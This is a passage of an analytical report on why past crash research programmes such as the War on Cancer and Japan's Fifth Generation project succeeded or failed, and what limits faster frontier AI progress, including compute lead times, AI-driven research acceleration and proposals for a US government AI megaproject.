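In December 1970 a panel of consultants told the US Senate that the country was spending far too little on cancer research. The government had spent about $200 million on it that year, or 89 cents a person, while cancer was killing 330,000 Americans annually. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, credits the idea of a new programme mainly to Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research. The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that Lasker had wanted a Manhattan Project against cancer since the Second World War.

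President Nixon took up the idea in January 1971. According to *National Cancer Act of 1971*, an archived official account, he asked for an extra $100 million and the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". He signed the Act that December and promised $1.6 billion over three years, according to History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50*. The NIH and most biomedical scientists had opposed the legislation because they knew how long it takes to turn research into treatments, and how often the attempt fails. Lasker's allies wanted a separate cancer agency, but Congress left the National Cancer Institute (NCI) inside the NIH and gave it more independence. By Scheffler's account, the NCI's budget roughly quadrupled within a few years.

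Many people expected a cure for cancer by 1976, the American bicentennial. History News Network says Nixon himself promised one by then, but the cancer specialist Otis Brawley, interviewed by Retro Report, remembers only that "some" people were predicting it. According to the National Cancer Institute, Nixon promised whatever money was necessary when he signed the National Cancer Act. By 1975, an NBC reporter told viewers that there was "little tangible to show" for it.

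The part of the campaign most like the Manhattan Project was a search for viruses that cause cancer in people. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) dates these programmes to 1964–1978, so the new money expanded existing work. The NCI planned to find a virus, develop a vaccine and prepare for mass production all at once, using management methods from NASA and the Defense Department. Overlapping these steps makes sense when the first will probably succeed. But according to Scheffler, people could not agree on whether human cancer viruses existed. He searched the scientific literature for a discovery that had persuaded researchers they did, and could not find one.

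The NCI's programme ended without producing a cancer vaccine, and most human cancers turned out not to come from viruses. But the research was useful in another way. In 1976, scientists studying a virus that causes tumours in chickens traced its cancer-causing gene to a normal gene in healthy cells. Researchers then found many more such genes, and two of the discoverers, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, won a Nobel Prize in 1989, according to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*. Scheffler thinks that without the NCI's money, scientists would have taken much longer to connect these viruses with the genetics of cancer. If so, the programme did save time, though on a discovery that was not its goal.

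It also nearly overlooked one of its best opportunities. In 1978 the NCI's director asked eminent scientists to review its progress. By Scheffler's account, Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued for a vaccine because the virus seemed to cause liver cancer. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, objected that nobody understood how the virus did so, and that preventing liver cancer in Africa was outside their mandate to fight cancer at home. The hepatitis B vaccine has since become one of the most effective ways to prevent cancer.

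America's cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34% by 2023, averting 4.8 million deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). About 70% of patients now survive for at least five years, up from half in the mid-1970s. The death rate is better evidence of progress because survival is measured from diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier can raise the five-year survival rate even if patients live no longer. *Cancer statistics, 2026* attributes the fall in deaths largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Research therefore accounts for only part of the fall, and the 1971 Act accounts for only part of research's contribution.

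Pierotti (2017), in *The molecular understanding of cancer*, says the war on cancer was not won quickly because scientists knew too little. They were still arguing about whether viruses or something else caused the disease. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, compares cancer research with Apollo in the centre's *Mission Possible?*. He says NASA had all the physics it needed, whereas cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science.

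The date was therefore impossible to meet, and a single cure was probably the wrong goal, since cancer is many diseases. But the effort as a whole was not a failure. It also left a network of cancer centres and clinical trials, although some of the money for this may have come from other fields. In 1974 the President's Cancer Panel, which the Act had set up to monitor progress, was already worried that the budgets of the other NIH institutes were stagnating.

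### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Its two main technical ideas were to use many processors at once and to use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the rule that all mammals are warm-blooded and the fact that a whale is a mammal, the computer can conclude that a whale is warm-blooded. The designers hoped that a machine that could do this very quickly, with enough facts and rules, would work out what its users wanted and do it.

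*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. At only about $42 million a year, it was small compared with Apollo or the War on Cancer. The engineers built many working prototypes, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, but hardly anyone wanted them. The ministry gave the software away, but it was still poorly received, according to Asia Business Daily. In a New York Times story reproduced by San José State University, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had first called the project reckless and now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

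Critics usually give two reasons for the failure. The first is that ordinary chips improved so quickly that expensive special-purpose machines soon lost their advantage. The second is that logic programming needs someone to write down the rules, and nobody knows the rules for recognising a face or understanding a joke. Computers can now translate, understand speech and answer questions in ordinary language using neural networks, which learn from examples. The goal was therefore achievable, but ten years was too short and the project had chosen the wrong method. More teams would not have helped much, because nearly all the work relied on that method.

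Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject this verdict. They say the project was meant to do basic research for the benefit of the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. They also count a follow-on project, which puts the end date at March 1995. On this view, the project delivered much of what it promised, though the public had clearly expected more. Its engineers also took their experience of parallel computing back to Japanese companies.

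The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven thought the planning was the most valuable part of the project. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he praises the organisers for bringing together Japan's leading experts, collecting information from around the world and building a consensus about the future. But planning by consensus may be partly why the project depended so heavily on one approach.

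### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Fear of Japan's project helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win money for its own programme. In 1983 it published a plan for machine intelligence that would cost $600 million over the first five years. It had spent about $1 billion on the programme by 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman.

DARPA promised the armed forces three demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for the Air Force's fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy's admirals manage a battle. Each needed advances in several fields at once, including chips, parallel computers, vision and speech recognition. The plan set dates for all these advances so that each would be ready when the next stage needed it.

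This made the schedule fragile. If a demonstration needs five new components, and each independently has a 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be is only 17%. Roland and Shiman describe how hard the managers found it to connect the parts. They also describe a disagreement between DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, who wanted dated demonstrations that would satisfy Congress, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office and cared more about general advances in the technology.

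In 1985 DARPA's autonomous vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace, and within two years it could go several times faster. But shadows and changing light confused its vision system, and it was nowhere near ready for a battlefield. DARPA ended the demonstrations in the late 1980s, and new managers moved the money towards faster computers. Roland and Shiman conclude that the initiative achieved important technical successes without producing machine intelligence.

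Those successes included better speech recognition, new parallel computers and early self-driving vans at Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers later helped to found the driverless car industry. Planning software that grew partly out of this research helped the American military schedule transport during the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA said this software alone had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI, but agencies tend to judge their own work generously. Strategic Computing missed its goal and its dates, but it was a productive research programme and might look like a success if DARPA had never promised the demonstrations.

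### The Human Brain Project

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of more than €1 billion. It eventually cost about €600 million, of which the EU paid roughly two-thirds. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the bid, had said in a 2009 talk that scientists could build a model of a human brain within ten years.

Scientists were a long way from being able to simulate a human brain. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells. In 2013, the only adult animal whose nervous system anyone had mapped completely was a worm with 302 of them, and biologists still could not predict the worm's behaviour from the map. Scientists also had no agreed test of success. A simulated brain could produce realistic electrical activity and still work quite differently from a real one.

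In 2014, within a year of the project's start, its leaders dropped much of the research on thinking and behaviour from its core programme, and hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. Mediators reported in 2015 that it needed clearer priorities and new governance. The project replaced its small executive committee, which included Markram, and focused increasingly on building shared tools.

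The project did reasonably well at building tools for neuroscientists. It left a detailed atlas of the human brain, a set of online research services called EBRAINS and two unusual computers whose circuits imitate nerve cells. Its researchers also built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons treat epilepsy, and began a clinical trial of them. But the attempt to simulate a whole brain failed completely. The project's defenders rightly point out that this was Markram's ambition and that the formal agreements with the EU promised much less, though the ambition had helped to win the money.

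### What the successful programmes had in common

The table compares these four programmes with the earlier ones. Its entries are judgements. "One buyer" means that a single customer could decide to use the result.

| Programme | Underlying science known | Success easy to recognise | Work could run in parallel | Skilled people available | One buyer | Free to change course | Main goal met in time |
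|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penicillin | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaria drugs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
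| Operation Warp Speed | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War on Cancer | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Strategic Computing | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Only the table's first two columns fit the outcomes well. The programmes that met their goals started with most of the science they needed and aimed for a result anyone could recognise, such as an explosion or a Moon landing. The four that fell short lacked both. Because the two conditions nearly always appear together, the table can't show which matters more.

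The other columns have clear exceptions. The Human Genome Project succeeded even though its results went to scientists everywhere rather than to one buyer. Strategic Computing fell short even though the American military was its buyer and its managers could change course. The Human Brain Project also fell short, although it had plenty of skilled people and much of its work could run in parallel.

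Chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. There are ten cases, leaving out the malaria programme, whose result was mixed. A column filled in by coin toss would match all ten results about once in 1,000 tries, and at least one of six such columns would do so about once in 170. These odds overstate the evidence because the cases are not independent. The wartime programmes took place during the same war, under the same agency and many of the same leaders, and the two computing projects pursued similar goals at the same time.

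Hindsight is a bigger problem, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each programme ended. In 1939, Fermi thought an atomic bomb was unlikely to work, though it is now easy to say that scientists knew enough to build one. In contrast, the Senate's cancer panel reported in 1970 that recent advances had opened up more promising research than ever before, and two months later a cancer doctor told ABC News that the field had never been "quite so ready to pop". If these people had filled in the first column at the time, the bomb might have had a "no" and cancer a "yes".

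The scientists who opposed the War on Cancer were more accurate, so a funder could reasonably consult researchers who have no stake in the programme. But such researchers can be too pessimistic. After the Second World War, experts disagreed about whether anyone could grow the polio virus outside a living host, a necessary step towards a vaccine. The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for an aggressive research campaign anyway. According to Scheffler, the campaign produced a vaccine much sooner than most of the experts had predicted.

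The polio programme is an exception to the pattern in the table, since some of the necessary science was missing and the money came from a charity rather than a government. It suggests that a crash programme can fill a gap in knowledge if the gap is narrow and the test of success is clear. Unfortunately, it also influenced cancer research, as NCI officials often cited it as proof that enough money could achieve an ambitious goal, and many virologists moved into the field once they were out of work because of the vaccine.

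A programme can also fail when the science is well known. In 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and oil shale. Chemists knew how to do this, and Germany had fuelled much of its air force from coal in the Second World War. The corporation was supposed to bring production to 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, but the price of oil fell, its products could not compete, and Congress closed it within six years. Adding more cases like this to the table would make the first column look less decisive.

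### Problems with no finishing line

Some economists think that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for most public problems, even when the science is fairly advanced. Richard Nelson has long been interested in why research does so much more for some needs than for others. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts the great advances against disease with the lack of progress in how schools teach children.

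Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, argues that a field improves quickly when researchers can test an idea cheaply, get a clear answer soon and repeat the result elsewhere. An engineer can try a new wing in a wind tunnel, but a new teaching method may take years to show its effects. If it works in one school, it may still fail in the next, because so much depends on the teacher and the pupils. Nelson concludes that spending heavily to improve practice in a poorly understood field is "a poor bet". He admits that scientists often use this argument to get money for themselves.

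Scurvy, one of Nelson's own examples, complicates this. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented it long before anyone knew about vitamins. They did not need to understand the disease, because the treatment was simple to describe and the patients obviously got better. Clear tests may therefore sometimes make up for weak science, as Blumberg also argued about the hepatitis B vaccine.

Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, make a related argument about climate change. Like Gross and Sampat, they point out that no single government customer decides whether to use the results. Clean energy also needs many technologies, whereas the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had to produce one. The new technologies have to compete with old ones that are cheaper at first and have powerful industries behind them. Even after a brilliant invention, its makers and users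 would spend decades making it cheaper and more reliable.

Mowery and colleagues therefore want long-term, stable funding for a variety of approaches, and a price on carbon to encourage people to adopt them. Funding for American energy research has instead been unstable. Measured in 1992 dollars, the Energy Department's annual research spending rose above $10 billion around 1980, when oil was expensive, and had fallen below $4 billion by the late 1990s. These swings discouraged private companies from investing. Rebecca Henderson and Richard Newell likewise conclude, in research published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (2009), that a short commitment to climate technology would probably disappoint, however intense.

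The best reply is that a problem without an end point can contain smaller problems that have one. No single invention will stop climate change, but a crash programme might produce a much cheaper battery several years early. Even a critical paper, *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012), says that programmes with a specific mission can be very valuable if their design suits the problem.

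A government can also create a buyer where none exists. Mowery and colleagues describe how the American military paid high prices for early computer chips, which gave manufacturers the experience to make them cheaply enough for other buyers. Warp Speed's advance orders likewise gave vaccine makers a customer.

Narrowing a crash programme to a smaller problem works only if someone can identify the right one. The NCI's search for a human cancer virus had a much clearer end point than the conquest of cancer, but it was still the wrong place to look for a general answer. A funder who is unsure which part of a problem matters most can first pay for small studies of several parts, then save the crash programme for one where an early result looks possible and useful.

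## What limits frontier AI research when money is plentiful?

Frontier AI already gets far more money than any of the crash programmes described so far. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Each of those programmes cost about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. If the paper is comparing peak years, the companies are spending at least $250 billion a year. Ten times that would be about 8% of American GDP, so nobody could repeat OSRD's 23-fold increase here.

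Leading AI developers get most of their money from investors rather than customers. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but their budgets still depend largely on what investors expect. If investors lost confidence, money could quickly become the main limit. Until then, raising money is easier than turning it into chips, electricity and skilled people.

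The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Data centres also need land, power and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. The leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but that figure includes salespeople and managers. Few people have led a frontier training run, so a company that wants someone with that experience usually has to hire from a rival, which can help the company without adding anyone to the field.

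### From a cheque to a better model

Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. It orders chips and starts building a data centre with enough power to run them. Meanwhile, its researchers use the chips they already have for small experiments, such as testing a new training method on a model a thousandth of the full size. They can run hundreds of these at once.

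Some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so after the small experiments, the researchers try the most promising methods in larger trial runs. The final run, which can take three months or more, can't start until the trial runs are done and the data centre is ready.

Experiments use much more compute than final training runs do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final runs. A chip shortage therefore slows the search for better methods as well as limiting the size of the finished model.

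The wait for compute depends on how much a company wants to buy. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the usual lead times at different levels of spending.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
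| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A company can run some of these steps in parallel, for instance by building a power station while a supplier makes the chips. But the work within each step often has to be done in order. To upgrade a chip factory, for example, the owner has to wait 12 to 18 months for new machines, install them, and then spend months learning to make chips with few defects.

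Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors prefer to see what one round of spending achieves before paying for the next, so longer lead times also delay their decisions. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

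That forecast may be too pessimistic. The 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity has not obviously slowed, although that figure is global and reflects better chips as well as more spending. Lead times are also partly a matter of choice. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre, which had over 100,000 chips, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Epoch AI suggests that investors could save more time by seeking permits before they have raised the money, but admits there is little evidence on how much time a given sum would save.

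Faster construction can shorten a project only so far, because training still takes time. Suppose a data centre would normally take two years to build, and the trial runs and final training run then take six months. Building it in 122 days cuts the total from thirty months to about ten, six of which are training. The company could shorten the training by using more chips, but only if it has them and does not use them to train a larger model instead.

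### Can compute replace researchers?

A funder who can increase only one input needs to know whether researchers and compute can replace each other. Good researchers can save compute by designing experiments carefully and running only the most useful ones. But if a method has to work on a large model, researchers must eventually test it on one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at AI companies, which is the percentage rise in compute per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. They used 27 observations covering staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

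If this elasticity is above 1, staff and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements. At 0, they are like taxis and drivers, where a company with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh taxi.

Whitfill and Wu's first model measures compute by the number of arithmetic operations it can perform, and gives an elasticity of substitution between staff and compute of 2.58. Their second measures compute by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of a frontier model, and gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore suggest that staff and compute are good substitutes in the first model but can't replace each other at all in the second.

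The answers differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose a company spends $10 million on staff and $10 million on compute for ten frontier experiments, or $1 million each. A few years later, a unit of compute costs a tenth as much, but a frontier experiment needs a hundred times as many units, so each experiment costs $10 million. The company now spends $20 million on the same staff, whose wages have doubled, and $100 million on another ten experiments.

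In the first model, this company bought a hundred times as much compute when compute got cheaper, so it seems willing to use compute in place of people. In the second, the price of an experiment rose five times as fast as wages, yet the company ran just as many experiments per employee, so it seems unable to replace experiments with labor.

The two models have very different implications for a crash budget. The table assumes that a company starts by spending equal amounts on staff and compute, that prices stay the same, and that frontier models do not grow.

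| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with ten times the staff | Effort with ten times the compute | Effort with ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first model) | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0 (about what the second model finds) | No change | No change | 10 times |

Multiplying only one input by ten costs 5.5 times the original budget. Even in the first model, this produces only 4.6 times the effort, so the funder would do better to increase both inputs equally. In the second model, all the extra money is wasted. If the duplication parameter, λ, is below 1, any increase in effort would produce a less than proportional increase in progress.

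Neither model is clearly right, and Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. The first has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if that model were correct.

The second model relies on the crude assumption that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, so the model was always likely to show that companies do not change that number when prices change. The ratio is also doubtful. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments that year implies a ratio 27 times higher, though the two sources may define research differently.

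A funder can avoid relying on either model by expanding staff and compute together. This is hard because a company can hire someone within months but may have to wait two years for a data centre.

### How quickly do AI researchers run out of easy ideas?

Economists have also tried to measure how much AI improves when the total amount of research doubles. They usually look at efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to get a given result. The return to research effort is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles, so a return of 2 means that efficiency quadruples.

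If AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates without more chips or people if the return is above 1, because each round of research makes a larger round possible, and gradually slows if the return is below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates and adds a new one.

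| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli's new estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli's estimate comes from comparing two growth rates. AI efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so efficiency doubled slightly more often. In the model, acceleration also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of acceleration because the inputs are too uncertain.

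Chan and colleagues, a group that includes staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, use estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if the return stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about eighteen months of full automation.

These estimates depend heavily on how fast efficiency has been growing, which researchers disagree about. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues list range from about threefold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, the return would be 1.3 at the low end and 2.7 at the high end. Tadepalli's calculation also counts only staff as research effort, although companies were giving those staff much more compute for experiments. If the compute caused much of the progress, hiring more people would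 achieve less than his estimate implies.

These estimates have the same weakness for a crash funder as the figures on Moore's law. In Jones's equation, the return is λ divided by (1 − φ), so you can't work out λ from the return alone, and λ determines the effect of a sudden increase in effort. The estimates are more useful for judging whether progress could sustain itself than for predicting what a large grant would do next year.

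### How close is AI to speeding up its own development?

AI systems do not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to help the human researchers. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

Historically, an efficiency gain of roughly 15% has raised a model's score by one point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research effort is about 1, so a 15% increase in research productivity raises efficiency by about 15%. Each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive to produce the next one. Above that threshold, progress would accelerate even if staff and compute stopped growing.

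Each additional point has so far raised engineers' productivity by an estimated 9%, which compounds to about a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers little clear benefit. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. If it was really twofold, each point added only 4%. But they also expect the benefit per point to rise, since a model that can finish a day's work alone helps a researcher much more than one that completes single lines of code. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If those reports are accurate, the rise from fourfold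 to twelvefold would exceed the 15% threshold per point if the models had improved by fewer than eight points over that period. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

The best evidence that does not rely on such reports comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs both Cunningham and Cotra. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

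METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR was still confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

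Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. The public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest. Progress on work that is harder to grade, such as choosing a research direction, may not have sped up as much.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the process but humans remained involved.

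Both findings could be correct. Anthropic may have better models for this work or may use them more heavily, and METR's lower figure for the whole industry suggests that Anthropic was unusual. Automating some steps can also speed up the whole process only slightly (Amdahl's law), particularly if people then spend longer checking the code.

Google DeepMind may since have changed its view. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is weaker than a claim of a measured speed-up, because AI could contribute a great deal while only keeping progress at its usual rate. METR's assessment is stronger evidence than either of Google DeepMind's statements, since outsiders made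 it using internal data. It is good evidence that AI has sped up research at one leading company, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

### Does AI make compute the tighter limit?

AI can already relieve part of the shortage of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reach expert level without becoming more expensive to run, one developer could use its existing compute to do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

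Using AI to speed up researchers is different from hiring more of them. Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's overall pace required AI to make its researchers about ten times as fast. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better methods, so methods had to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their methods. If labour and compute matter equally, researchers had to work four to nine times as fast to achieve that rate, and faster still once they had used up the easier ideas.

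Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up it got from AI by hiring any number of people. One researcher who works ten times as fast avoids the coordination that slows down a team of ten. AI may therefore shorten some serial steps that extra staff cannot.

AI systems that do research need compute to run and more compute to test their ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among running these AI researchers, running their experiments, training models and serving customers.

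Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit because part of the acceleration came from extra research compute. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. When AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them proportionally more compute. Labour then accounts for 55% of their combined effect and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in this ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra research compute.

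METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this does not rule out a large increase in compute for experiments. Tadepalli's figures assume that Anthropic could get the extra compute when it wanted it. If chips were scarce, the company may have added less, and AI would have contributed more.

The same equation shows why AI makes chips more valuable. If AI multiplies research labour by ten and compute stays the same, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast, and each additional chip adds 3.5 times as much progress as before. If labour and compute are closer to complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, the extra labour achieves little without more chips.

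Tadepalli's earlier simulations also suggest that compute will be a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do. In 80% of them, the tighter limit was the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips could supply. The simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments and training, so they probably understate how much compute limits progress.

Better methods may not remove the need for larger training runs either. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the first stage of training has become about 2.5 times more efficient each year for frontier models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many new methods work well only at large scale, AI researchers who can run only small experiments will eventually stop making much difference.

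A shortage of compute has not yet stopped AI R&D from accelerating at Anthropic. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. The company may have been able to move chips from other uses, which it cannot do indefinitely.

People who are good at choosing which research to pursue will probably remain scarce until AI matches them at it. A funder who wants faster progress in 2027 would also mostly have to take chips from another use or another company, because building more takes too long. Money committed now could increase the world's supply of chips in 2028 or later, when AI may be able to use them to do much more of the research.

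## How much could a state AI megaproject speed things up?

A US government AI megaproject could probably bring one very large training run forward by about a year, mainly by pooling chips that companies already own or have ordered. The resulting system's abilities would arrive less than a year early, because they also depend on training methods, which a bigger computer does not supply. The government could now contribute more with powers that companies lack than with money. For example, it could merge rivals' resources and put the project's orders ahead of everyone else's.

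### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential series of essays. One essay, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and that the work will be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He thinks this could happen without outright nationalisation. The leading AI companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing firms. The companies would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

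Aschenbrenner supports a state project more for security and control than for speed. He thinks a private company could never protect its models from determined Chinese spying, and that no chief executive should command what would, at least at first, be the most powerful weapon in the world. He expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" but sees no better option.

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 32 to Congress was a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains". The commission wanted the government to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them, according to extracts in *U.S.-China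 Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024).

Aschenbrenner also wants allies to join. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would bring parts of the chip supply chain. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic research. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. Some people would prefer an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. In the strictest versions, only this laboratory could train the most capable models. An allied project would have more chips and people, but its members would first have to agree where to put it and who could use the results.

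### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates the largest training run that an American project could manage by the end of 2027. It assumes that the government would pool private compute, have plenty of political support and spend $244 billion a year. That is 0.8% of GDP, the share that NASA as a whole received at its peak, and about twice the share that went to Apollo alone.

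| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the yearly $244 billion that pays for hardware | 80% | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of buying, with 30% more computing per dollar each year | 3.99 times one year's purchase | Worth $779 billion at 2025 prices |
| Speed per dollar, in FLOP per second | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Gain from using shorter, less precise numbers | 2 times | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
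| Share of top speed that chips reach in training | 40% | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

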